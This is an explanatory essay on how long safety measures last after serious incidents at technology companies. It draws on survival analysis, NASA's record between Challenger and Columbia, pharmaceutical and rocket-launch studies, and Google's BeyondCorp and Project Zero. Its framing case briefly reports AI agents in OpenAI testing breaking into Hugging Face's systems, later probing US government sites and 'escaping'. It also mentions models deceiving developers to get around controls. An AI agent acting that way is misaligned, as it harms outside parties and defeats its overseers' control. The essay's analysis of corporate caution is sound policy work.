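# How long caution lasts after a serious safety incident at a technology company

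## What counts as caution and how its duration is measured

Technology companies usually become more careful after a serious safety incident, such as a data breach, a fatal accident or a scandal over harmful content. They stop the activity that went wrong, hire safety staff, spend more on protection and write new rules. Some of these measures disappear within weeks, while others outlast the managers who introduced them. How long they last matters to everyone who relies on them, including customers, regulators, insurers and competitors deciding whether to slow down too.

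In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps with little human direction. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed what the company had changed. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had begun to isolate its research computers more strictly from the internet. It had also expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. An outsider reading that list would want to know which changes would still be in place after a month, a year and five years.

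The scope of the halt matters as much as its length. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well, comes after pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining in its announcement.

### Four kinds of measure

A caution measure is any step a company takes to lower risk after an incident, if that step slows its work, requires spending or limits features. An apology does none of these, so it does not count. Caution measures include halts, added spending or staff, internal rules and external obligations. These end in such different ways that an average duration across all of them would not accurately describe any one type.

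A halt is a temporary stop to an activity, such as training a model, testing vehicles or offering a feature. Companies intend halts to end, so a short one is not in itself a sign of fading caution. It is often unclear when a halt ended, because work can resume in stages. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models (the most capable AI models) in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then cleared the remaining work item by item. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, were still waiting. Each activity therefore needs its own end date. Halts also recur. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported a second halt in late September, and OpenAI expected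 to "hit pause" again. Two short halts with work in between should be counted as two cases, because joining them into one three-month halt would greatly overstate the caution.

Added spending and staff seldom have an end date, because budgets shrink gradually and companies don't announce the vacancies they leave unfilled. An analyst has to choose a baseline and a threshold before looking at the data, for example by counting an increase as reversed once half of it is gone. Shares are usually more informative than totals because companies grow. If a security team stays at 100 people while the company doubles its headcount, the team's share of staff halves.

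An internal rule is a policy that a company sets for itself and can withdraw on its own. It has no expiry date, so it can last for decades or end at any time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered OpenAI's plan to revise its own rules after the incident. The company presented the revision as a way to add safeguards, but it could later remove them the same way.

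An external obligation is a duty that a company owes to a regulator, court, insurer or industry body and cannot end alone. One example is the law SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which requires large AI developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. How long such a duty lasts depends on legislatures, judges and contract dates, and hardly at all on the mood inside the company.

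A change counts as lasting if it is still in place after the halt has ended and public attention has faded. It can involve staff, spending, internal rules or external obligations.

### Open and quiet reversals

A measure is reversed on the date the company ends it, replaces it with a clearly weaker one, or stops applying it. The last is the hardest to detect. For example, a company can keep a rule that requires a safety review before every launch but lay off the reviewers. It can also grant exemptions, at first for emergencies and later for any product with a deadline, or stop punishing people who ignore the rule. In all three cases, anyone who checks only the published policy will record the measure as still in force.

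External obligations can lapse just as quietly, when an agency stops inspecting or no one enforces a court order. An outsider can usually date a quiet reversal only to the period between the last time someone saw the company apply the measure and the first time someone saw that it did not.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can still weaken its risk framework, but it has to do so publicly. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. These requirements don't cover measures outside the framework, such as the size of a safety team that the framework doesn't mention.

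### Survival curves, half-lives and censored cases

Medical statisticians worked out long ago how to measure durations when some cases are unfinished. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains why ordinary averages fail. When a study ends, some patients have not yet relapsed or died, so their true times are unknown, and the known times typically include many early events and few late ones. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* notes that "survival" can refer to any event of interest, which here is the reversal of caution.

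A survival curve gives the share of measures still in force at each time after the incident. The half-life is the time by which companies have reversed half of a set of measures. It corresponds to median survival in *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* (Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha, 2020). A censored case is a measure still in force when the data end, so only its minimum duration is known.

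Suppose five imaginary companies each adopt the same rule after an incident: a second engineer must approve any test that has internet access.

| Company | Months observed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Rule ended |
| B | 5 | Rule ended |
| C | 8 | Still in force when the data end |
| D | 14 | Rule ended |
| E | 24 | Still in force when the data end |

Company C's incident was recent, so its record is short. The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, keeps C in the count for as long as anyone observed it and then removes it without treating it as a reversal. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* gives the formula:

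S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one factor for each time up to t at which a reversal occurs. In each factor, d is the number of reversals at that time and n is the number of measures still under observation just before it.

One of the five rules ends at two months, which lowers the curve to 80%. One of the remaining four ends at five months, which lowers it to 80% × 3/4 = 60%. Company C drops out at eight months, which doesn't change the curve. Only D and E are left at 14 months, when D's rule ends and the curve falls to 60% × 1/2 = 30%. It stays at 30% until the data end. The half-life is 14 months, because that is when the curve first falls to half or below.

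Cruder methods make caution look much shorter-lived than it was. Dropping the two censored cases leaves durations of 2, 5 and 14 months, with a median of 5. Treating the censored cases as if they had ended on the last day of data gives a median of 8. Both errors are easy to make with recent incidents, where most measures are still running. The correct figure is fragile too, because a single decision at company D moved the curve from 60% to 30%. With so few cases, a half-life is a rough guide. If the curve never falls to half, an analyst can say only that the half-life exceeds the period observed.

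### How serious is the incident?

Durations can be compared only between incidents of roughly similar severity, because a company that nearly had an accident is under different pressures from one that killed 40 people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-level scale of harm that they had adapted from earlier work. The table below gives three of the scale's ten categories, with a level 0 added for near misses.

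| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Near miss | None, but safeguards failed | None | None |
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data, up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data, up to 1 million people |
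| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion and above | Global loss of privacy |

The scale has no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, as one of the experts pointed out, and the same level may not be equally bad in every column. Ratings also vary with the rater. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to score reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Spot checks suggested that the model's score differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of the incidents.

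The near-miss level is based on an idea from nuclear safety. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* rates events from 0 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. The scale includes failures of protection even when nobody was hurt. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled safety systems and was rated 3, one level below the lowest rating for an event that causes a death from radiation. Near misses in AI should be treated similarly. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) rated the actual harm from an exposed database on a platform for AI agents at level 2 or 3, with the potential for 4 or 5 if someone had exploited it.

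A moderate AI agent incident is an unauthorized action by an AI agent that does limited, recoverable harm to outsiders and causes no deaths. It is rated level 2, or level 3 if only its financial or privacy harm reaches that level. The July 2026 intrusion fits this definition. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

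"Recoverable" needs a separate test because a small harm can be permanent. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's action partly by whether some operation can restore the earlier state. For example, discarding a draft is reversible, but deleting a file from a store with no version history is not. Two of its other criteria are whether the effect reaches other parties and whether the action gives anyone standing access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sort losses of control over AI by severity and by how hard they are to stop. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that do some harm but are relatively easy to contain, which is close to the moderate incident.

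Many of the risk scales and laws meant for AI disasters start above the level of a moderate incident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses six levels of harm, and the lowest starts at one death when harm is counted in deaths. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues object that a breach harming 10,000 users could fall below both thresholds. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most moderate incidents would still trigger no report under SB 53, so the caution that follows them will consist largely of measures the company chose itself.

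### Three measurement traps

Measuring caution from the date a company announces a measure can overstate how long the caution lasted, because the measure may not yet have been in effect. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, which leaves unclear how many were in effect that day. Relying on news reports can cause the opposite error. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company "would pause" some training, but OpenAI's own post that day described the two-week pause in the past tense. A dataset built from news reports would have dated the start of the pause too late. How long a measure lasts also doesn't show whether it works, even when it is fully implemented. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported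 that the upgrades OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient by September.

The cases people remember are not typical. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* notes a related problem with incident counts, which mix the frequency of harm with how widely people use AI and how readily they report trouble. Memory also distorts estimates of duration. Someone who lists the famous security programmes of the past 20 years will find mostly ones that lasted, because those that folded after six months left little trace. A similar problem arises in patient registries, where some people enter the records late. According to *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, ignoring late entry leads to an overestimate of survival. News coverage biases the sample in the opposite direction, because companies make news by dropping a solemn promise but not by keeping it.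 Researchers can address both biases by listing the incidents first, without regard to what followed, and then tracing every company forward.

A measure may also end because it worked. Doctors who study how long patients stay on a drug face the same ambiguity. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* lists side effects, ineffectiveness and remission among the reasons for stopping, and only remission is a good outcome. Treating the good endings as censored cases does not solve the problem. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* describes five patients with artificial hips, of whom three need a repeat operation and two die without one. The true share of repeat operations is therefore 60%. The standard method, which censors the deaths, gives 100% because it assumes that the patients who died would eventually have needed one too.

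The same thing happens with the five imaginary companies. Suppose B dropped its approval rule because it had moved all its tests to computers with no internet connection, so there was nothing left to approve. Treating B as censored puts the share of abandoned rules at 60% after 14 months. Counting B's ending as a separate outcome gives 50% abandoned, 20% no longer needed and 30% still in force. Real cases are harder to sort, because the company is often the only judge of whether a precaution is still needed. Condon reported that OpenAI promised in September to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but outsiders can't check how confident a company is. If a company sets a condition before the halt begins that someone else can verify, it is much easier to tell whether the halt ended because the work was finished or because the company lost patience.

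### Three views of what happens next

If caution fades, measures of every kind should weaken as attention moves elsewhere and commercial pressure returns, so the survival curve should keep falling towards zero. If incidents change companies permanently, halts should end but many of the new rules, staff and habits should stay, so the curve should drop early and then level off well above zero. If outside enforcement determines how long caution lasts, measures should last about as long as someone outside the company can compel them, so external obligations should survive while internal rules and added spending decay.

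## The view that caution fades as attention and pressure shift

Precautions are a continuing expense, while the accidents they prevent never appear in a company's accounts. Right after an incident, managers accept the expense because customers, reporters and regulators are watching and everyone remembers what went wrong. People who think caution fades argue that the scrutiny and the memories weaken on their own while the expense remains, so precautions can weaken without anyone deciding to be careless. They expect little to be left of the measures eventually unless something renews the caution, such as another incident or repeated inspections.

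### How attention moves on

The economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and fades in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 article about American concern for the environment. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. At first, a problem worries experts but few others. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. In the third stage, they learn what they would have to give up for a solution. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention. Downs added that agencies and programmes founded during the alarm usually outlast it.

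The management scholar Francisco Polidoro applied similar reasoning to organizations in UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to do Better Remembering Lessons* (2016). Politicians, regulators and the media turn to other matters. Within the organization, a period without failures creates a false sense of security, cost-cutting resumes, and new executives take over. Staff turnover matters even if no one forgets the incident. If 15% of employees leave each year, fewer than half of those who lived through it remain five years later.

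Polidoro's example from business is BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 in 2010. These accidents are weak evidence that caution fades, because they happened in different parts of a very large company, and BP may never have become much more careful after the first.

### Drift towards the limit of safe work

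Precautions can weaken even in a company where everyone means well. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as movement within three limits. Crossing one bankrupts the company, crossing another makes the workload unbearable, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people constantly try small variations in how they do it. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules, but two pressures give them a direction. Managers favour variations that save money, which moves the organization away from bankruptcy, and workers favour variations that save effort, which moves them away from overload. Both pressures push work towards the limit of safety. If the organization crosses that limit and can't get back, it has an accident.

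Backup protections make this drift hard to see. Suppose a rule requires a second engineer to approve any test with internet access. If the company also isolates its test computers and monitors its models, skipping the approval once has no visible effect. Another team may relax the monitoring because it counts on the approvals, also without visible effect. Each shortcut is safe only as long as the other protections hold, and no one sees all the shortcuts together. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences tend to deteriorate when cost pressure dominates. Court reports on several disasters fitted this pattern. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, for example, people in different parts of the shipping company had each been trying to keep costs down.

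Rasmussen's model gives reason to doubt the usual responses to an incident. A safety campaign counteracts the two pressures, but Rasmussen argued that it works only while it continues. A wide safety margin also tends to shrink, because people adapt by using it up. Rasmussen preferred to make the limit visible and let people learn to work near it.

Rasmussen's model predicts that caution will fade but not how quickly, so it is consistent with a precaution that lasts six months or one that lasts 20 years. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the model into a computer simulation and reproduced the predicted drift away from caution. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often real companies behave this way.

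### Drug companies after serious errors

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) provide more systematic evidence from the pharmaceutical industry. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, they studied all the companies that introduced newly approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error in that period, according to *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016). Such errors can force a company to withdraw a drug, or lead regulators to refuse approval or add a boxed warning to the drug's label.

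The researchers inferred each company's priorities from its output. They treated patent applications as a sign of attention to innovation, and treated drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials as signs of attention to safety. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more testing and published more of these articles. The effect on safety weakened over time, and other activities regained attention and led to later errors. The researchers call this oscillation. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company giving equal attention to safety and to its other goals.

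Because the study covers a whole industry, it avoids the bias of looking only at famous cases. But its measure of safety can rise or fall for other reasons. Companies end a clinical trial once they have answered the research question, so a fall in testing can mean that a company completed its research. Regulators may also have demanded some of the extra trials, in which case the rise partly reflects an external obligation. Eight years is also a short time to observe companies going through a full cycle.

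### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

Haunschild and colleagues built their theory from NASA's history before testing it on drug companies, so that history illustrates the theory but can't serve as an independent test of it. The NASA case is still useful because investigators dated the rise and fall of individual measures over 17 years.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission blamed a failed joint in a booster rocket, and managers who had come to accept damage to the joint's rubber seals as a tolerable risk. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven, because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. By then, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), several practices from before Challenger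 had returned: too little concern about unexpected results, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure.

| Measure after Challenger | What became of it | Time after Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to shuttle flights | Ended in September 1988, after NASA redesigned the joint | 32 months |
| Heavy safety inspection | Savings drive from early 1991; tens of thousands of required inspections dropped under a 1996 contract | 5 to 10 years |
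| Control of the shuttle programme from headquarters | Returned to the Johnson Space Center in February 1996; back at headquarters in 2002 | 10 years |
| Safety office at headquarters | Still existed in 2003, but never had the authority that the commission recommended | Not abolished |
| Procedure for starting an accident investigation | Used within two hours of the loss of Columbia | Still in use after 17 years |

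The drive to cut costs began less than three years after flights resumed. From 1993 to 2002, the shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell 42%, from 30,091 to 17,462. In 1995, a committee advising NASA called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that the agency oversee it much less. NASA then handed many operations and substantial responsibility for safety to a single contractor.

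NASA's caution after the Challenger accident faded without any change of policy. After the accident, the agency had begun to sort problems into "in-family" ones, which engineers had seen before, and "out-of-family" ones, which were supposed to get more attention. Foam struck the shuttles so often that engineers came to regard it as "in-family" and treated it as a maintenance matter, so the sorting system made a familiar danger easier to dismiss. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit and damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier ones of its kind, and Columbia launched about three months later.

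But some of NASA's weakness in 2003 came from reforms that had been incomplete from the start, rather than from fading caution. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites a 1990 government review which found that NASA had no independent and effective safety organization. Safety offices at its field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Counting these flaws as caution lost between 1986 and 2003 would overstate the decline.

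The White House and Congress also forced some of the cuts by holding down spending, while NASA put the International Space Station ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. This fits the view that caution fades as pressure shifts, but a technology company with fast-growing revenue may not face the same budget pressure.

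The investigation procedure is the clearest exception to fading. It takes almost no money or effort in a year without accidents, so neither managers nor workers gain by dropping it. If Rasmussen is right, precautions like this should last much longer than those that slow work every day. The investigators thought the shuttle could not fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

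### A constant rate of decay

The simplest mathematical version of this view is that caution jumps at an incident and then loses a constant share of what remains of the jump:

C(t) = B + J × e^(−kt)

Here C is the level of caution t months after the incident, B is the ordinary level, J is the size of the jump, and k is the monthly rate of decay. The half-life of the extra caution is about 0.69/k months. If k is 0.05, half of the extra caution is gone after about 14 months and about 95% after five years. Another serious incident produces another jump.

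This form suits quantities such as spending. For measures that are either in force or not, the share still in force after time t is e^(−kt), so each remaining measure has the same chance of ending in the next month, however old it is.

Liu and Triantis use a nearly identical equation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. In their model, attention to safety grows only when a serious error occurs, and it grows more if it had fallen far below the desired level. It always erodes in proportion to its current level. Without new errors it would fall to zero, whereas in the equation above it returns to an ordinary level B. They built the model from earlier research and added no new data, so the constant rate of erosion is an assumption. That rate may be slow, since they cite evidence that organizations forget lessons from failure more slowly than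 lessons from success.

A survival curve that levels off well above zero would count against constant decay, but only if the measures are of the same kind. Suppose half of a sample consists of halts with a half-life of one month, and the other half consists of internal rules with a half-life of five years. After one year 44% of the measures are still in force, and after two years 38% are, so the curve seems to have levelled off even though each kind of measure decays at a constant rate. An analyst therefore has to look at each kind separately and check whether measures that have lasted several years end less often than new ones. If they do, the rate isn't constant, and some of the caution may be permanent.

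If fading attention and commercial pressure cause the decline in caution, companies should drop safety measures more often after news coverage stops or when profits are under strain. The explanation fails if companies drop them just as often while reporters are still covering the incident, or if they mostly drop them on dates that a court or regulator set years earlier.

Someone who believes that caution fades can explain any lasting caution by saying that it fades slowly. To make the claim testable, they have to name a half-life before looking at the data. If they predict that half of all internal rules will be gone within three years, and most are still in force after ten, they were wrong about internal rules. A decline over 50 years would not make the prediction right, because it would be too slow to have much bearing on the decisions of customers, regulators or competitors.

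### When less caution is reasonable

A decline in caution from its peak isn't necessarily a mistake. Companies overreact under public pressure, some measures turn out not to work, and the money may reduce more risk elsewhere. Extra safety work can also reduce innovation, as the fall in patent applications at drug companies suggests. Polidoro said that neither goal is "necessarily better than the other" and that companies have to compromise.

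NASA's 1991 savings drive responded to a perception that the agency had overreacted to Challenger. A 1994 budget analysis called the early cuts a "healthy tightening up", and another review that year found that most of the savings came from efficiencies that did not significantly affect the shuttle programme's basic content. Yet the Columbia investigators concluded that by 2003 the programme was "operating too close to too many margins". The first cuts may well have been sensible, but NASA had no reliable way to tell when it had cut enough.

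The equation can't settle this, because B is only the level to which caution returns, and that level may be too low. The reasons a company gives for relaxing are more informative. It has good reason to relax if tests show that a check never catches anything, or if a new design removes the hazard. It can also decide in advance how far it is willing to cut. A long run without accidents is a much worse reason. In 1989, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that a shuttle with 98% reliability would have a 50-50 chance of being lost within 34 flights. Even a vehicle that dangerous could easily complete 30 flights and look safe.

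In 1999, a review team found that NASA was using past success to justify accepting more risk. But Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle programme at headquarters, had earlier used the same record to argue against change, saying that ten years without an accident were a reason to keep control of the programme at headquarters. He resigned when NASA decided to return control to the Johnson Space Center.

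## The view that incidents leave permanent change

People who think incidents change companies permanently argue that part of the response stops depending on attention because it becomes part of the company's products, routines and careers. If a company has rebuilt its systems, retrained its engineers and hired people to run the new systems, ending the measure takes a decision, a budget and months of work. Carrying on as usual therefore keeps some measures in place, whereas in Rasmussen's model precautions weaken while everyone carries on as usual.

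### Lessons from failed launches

Statistical evidence from the rocket industry supports this view. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied whether organizations that launch rockets into orbit improve through their successes or their failures. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

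The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of a launch failure depended on the organization's past successes and failures. If more past failures were associated with a lower risk of failing again, they interpreted this as learning from failure. To measure forgetting, they added a depreciation parameter, which gives older experience less weight. They estimated that after one year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

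If knowledge kept disappearing at those rates, half of what an organization learned from a failure would be gone after about six years, and half of what it learned from a success after less than eight months. After 17 years, the time between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, about 14% of the knowledge from a failure would remain. Taken literally, the result implies that even knowledge from failure fades, though slowly. But a single rate is an average over everything an organization learned, so we can't tell from it whether a redesigned part lasts indefinitely while new habits disappear within two years.

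The researchers argue that failure makes organizations investigate, write down the causes and assign responsibility. Near misses rarely have this effect. NASA hardly investigated the foam strike of October 2002 because that mission had succeeded, whereas the loss of Columbia led to 29 recommendations (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). Lasting change is therefore more likely after a disaster than after an incident that did little damage.

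*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* raises a serious objection to the standard statistical model for studying learning from failure. Applied to random data in which nobody learned anything, the model routinely showed strong learning. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used similar methods.

Part of the problem is how past successes and failures are counted. In the launches after an organization's third failure, up to and including its fourth, the number of past failures stays at three while the number of past successes keeps rising, and the last launch is always the one that fails. The same is true of every such group of launches, except that the most recent group usually hasn't ended in a failure yet. Failures therefore seem to follow an accumulation of successes, and the model makes past successes look harmful and past failures look helpful. Running totals like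 these also cause the usual significance tests to produce false positives far too often.

When the researchers applied the standard model to liver transplants in the United States, the apparent learning was only about half as strong as in random data. They then tried a method without these flaws, which looked at whether the previous operation at the same centre had failed, and found no sign of learning. This doesn't refute Madsen and Desai, whose control variables may have reduced the distortion. Giving less weight to old experience may also have helped, because it keeps the totals from growing indefinitely. Still, the 89% figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

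Madsen and Desai also measured knowledge rather than caution, inferring it from launch results without tracking which precautions were still in force. An organization can drop an inspection and still launch more reliably because the part that used to fail now has a better design. Lessons can therefore last even while attention to safety weakens, as Haunschild and colleagues found it did at drug companies.

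### Google after the 2010 intrusion

Google's response to a break-in shows how a measure can become part of a company. In December 2009, Google detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed the theft a month later and reported that the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. According to iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*, Google responded partly by requiring employees to make a business case for using Windows.

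Google also redesigned how employees reach internal systems. Previously, any device on the company's network could connect directly to internal services, and employees elsewhere joined the network through a VPN, an encrypted link. Under the new design, called BeyondCorp, being on the network no longer gives anyone access. Access depends on what the company knows about the user and the device, and the system checks every request, even after the user has logged in (Google, 2019).

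The move took years, according to *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017). Google first gave every device a digital certificate to identify it. It then built a second network with no direct route to the servers and moved devices over gradually. A program on employees' computers recorded which traffic the new network would block, so engineers could repair or replace the affected applications before devices moved. Once most web applications worked, an automated process moved more than half of the company's devices within a year. Google later made the new network the default, one site at a time. It gave temporary exceptions to some essential services that didn't meet the new requirements, but only if they had a concrete plan to comply, which guarded against exemptions gradually weakening the policy.

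BeyondCorp is still in use more than 15 years after the intrusion, so it is a censored case, meaning that its full duration is not yet known. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) says that Google adopted it "without compromising our own agility and ability to innovate". *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) labels BeyondCorp "legacy" in a comparison table, but the successor it describes keeps the old checks and adds new ones for each action by a person or an AI agent. Suppose an AI agent with permission to read sales reports tries to open a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow this if the agent and the employee directing it both had valid credentials. The new system also considers what the employee works on and how sensitive the document is.

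Valente and Zalewski think the addition is necessary because Google designed BeyondCorp on the assumption that users were people working at human speed. A measure can therefore stay fully in force but provide less protection over time. Google employees wrote most of the published accounts of BeyondCorp, and the company has an interest in presenting the project as a success because it sells access controls of this kind.

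It is also unclear how much of the redesign the intrusion caused. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) dates the start of the project to 2010, and a web page titled *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* describes it as a response to Operation Aurora. But when Google listed its reasons in 2019, it put productivity before security and didn't mention the intrusion. More employees were working outside the office, where the VPN was a nuisance, and contractors needed access to only some systems. Google might have rebuilt its network anyway, though perhaps several years later.

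The link to the intrusion is weaker still for Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for unknown security flaws in widely used software, mostly from other companies, since 2014. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The policy counts only five exceptions in 12 years. The team is still active, and its public log, *Reporting Transparency*, lists more than 20 flaws it reported in October 2026 alone. In early November 2026, the log also listed six flaws that were still unfixed after their deadlines. Five of them were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the team puts pressure on its employer too.

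### Why companies keep what they have built

A simple calculation shows how a measure can survive after managers have forgotten the incident. Let c be the yearly cost of keeping the measure, including any delay it causes. Let b be the yearly benefit that managers can see, such as lower support costs, and let R be the one-off cost of removing it. Removal then pays for itself after

R / (c − b) years

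and never does if b is at least as large as c. The accidents that the measure prevents don't count towards b.

Suppose an access system costs a company $3 million a year and saves it $2 million a year in support, while going back to the old network would cost $10 million. Removing the system would take ten years to pay off, and few managers would propose it. Suppose the company also requires a second approval for every test, which costs $2 million a year in delays and has no visible benefit. Ending this rule would take a memo and some retraining, cost $100,000, and pay off in less than three weeks.

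The money already spent on engineering does not appear in the formula because the company can't recover it. It still matters indirectly, by raising R. After Google had adapted its applications to the new network and moved its devices there, going back would have required another long migration. Sunk costs may also influence managers who don't want to admit that an expensive project was unnecessary, but that effect is harder to measure.

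People whose jobs depend on a safety measure have reason to defend it and find new uses for it. Peck and colleagues report that Google trained selected support technicians as "champions" of BeyondCorp, and Project Zero is an entire team built around one kind of safety work. But having such people isn't always enough to keep a measure in place. Google wrote in 2019 that it kept confirming that the business still understood and valued BeyondCorp, which it would have had little reason to do if BeyondCorp could last without that effort.

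Customers can also keep a company from dropping a measure. Google Cloud's *BeyondCorp Enterprise* promoted a commercial version with endorsements from Citrix and VMware, and Google Cloud's *Chrome Enterprise Premium documentation* now describes similar access controls in the company's browser. Google would struggle to sell these if it went back to trusting its own office network. Customers only exert this pressure when they can see or buy the measure, and few would notice if a company dropped an internal review.

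### Measures that become cheap and measures that stay costly

Neither BeyondCorp nor Project Zero slows Google's business much. Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that BeyondCorp's productivity gains "easily outweigh" the cost of introducing it, largely because remote employees needed the VPN much less. Project Zero's deadlines apply to Google's products, but most of the manufacturers that must meet them are other companies.

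Both measures became cheap, or were cheap for Google from the start. Most of the cost of a redesign typically comes at the beginning, and engineers can reduce the rest through automation and practice. Other measures stay expensive because the company pays again each time it uses them, which is unavoidable when the purpose is delay. If a company waits two weeks before each release so that testers can look for problems, better software can shorten the paperwork but not the wait, which may become more expensive as sales grow. An AI developer may likewise learn to train models cheaply on computers without internet access, but a month's pause will always delay training by a month.

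Some delays can safely be shortened. If automated tests find in an hour the same problems that reviewers used to find in ten days, the company loses nothing by dropping the longer review. But the time itself is valuable when engineers need it to understand what went wrong. *Take Your Time?*, a study of satellite launches from 1957 to 2017, argues that organizations usually learn more by repeating an activity faster, but that a slower pace helps after a recent failure. If so, the delay is most useful just when the company is under pressure to resume work.

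The best examples of permanent change are therefore weak evidence of how long companies will tolerate delay. A fairer test would sort measures by their expected running costs at adoption and then track how long each one lasts. NASA's record after Challenger is consistent with a distinction between cheap and costly measures, since the cheap investigation procedure outlasted the costly inspections. A company that kept an expensive delay for many years, although no outsider required it, would be evidence against the distinction.

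Google did keep one delay for about five years, but it put little burden on the company. From 2021, Project Zero gave users an extra 30 days to install a repair before it published the details of a flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the end of this period in November 2026. Attackers with AI tools can now work out a flaw from the repair almost immediately, so withholding the details no longer protects users. Google ended the extra period for this reason, not because it had lost patience with a precaution that still worked. It is also shortening the main deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

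The same announcement shows that a measure that takes little effort can become burdensome again. Project Zero used to negotiate with manufacturers over whether they had really fixed a flaw and whether they deserved more time. That was manageable when the team found a few flaws a year in a given product. With AI, it finds several a week in some products, and Silvanovich writes that these negotiations are "quickly becoming unmanageable". The team will still track repairs, but it will publish flaws on schedule whether or not the manufacturer has fixed them.

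## The view that caution lasts as long as outsiders enforce it

Google's executives could end BeyondCorp or Project Zero whenever they chose. People who hold the third view think every measure a company adopts on its own has this weakness, because the people who pay for the measure can also end it. An external obligation, or a halt that a regulator has ordered, remains in force when attention inside the company fades. These people would therefore predict how long a measure will last by asking who can end it and what the company would lose by ignoring it.

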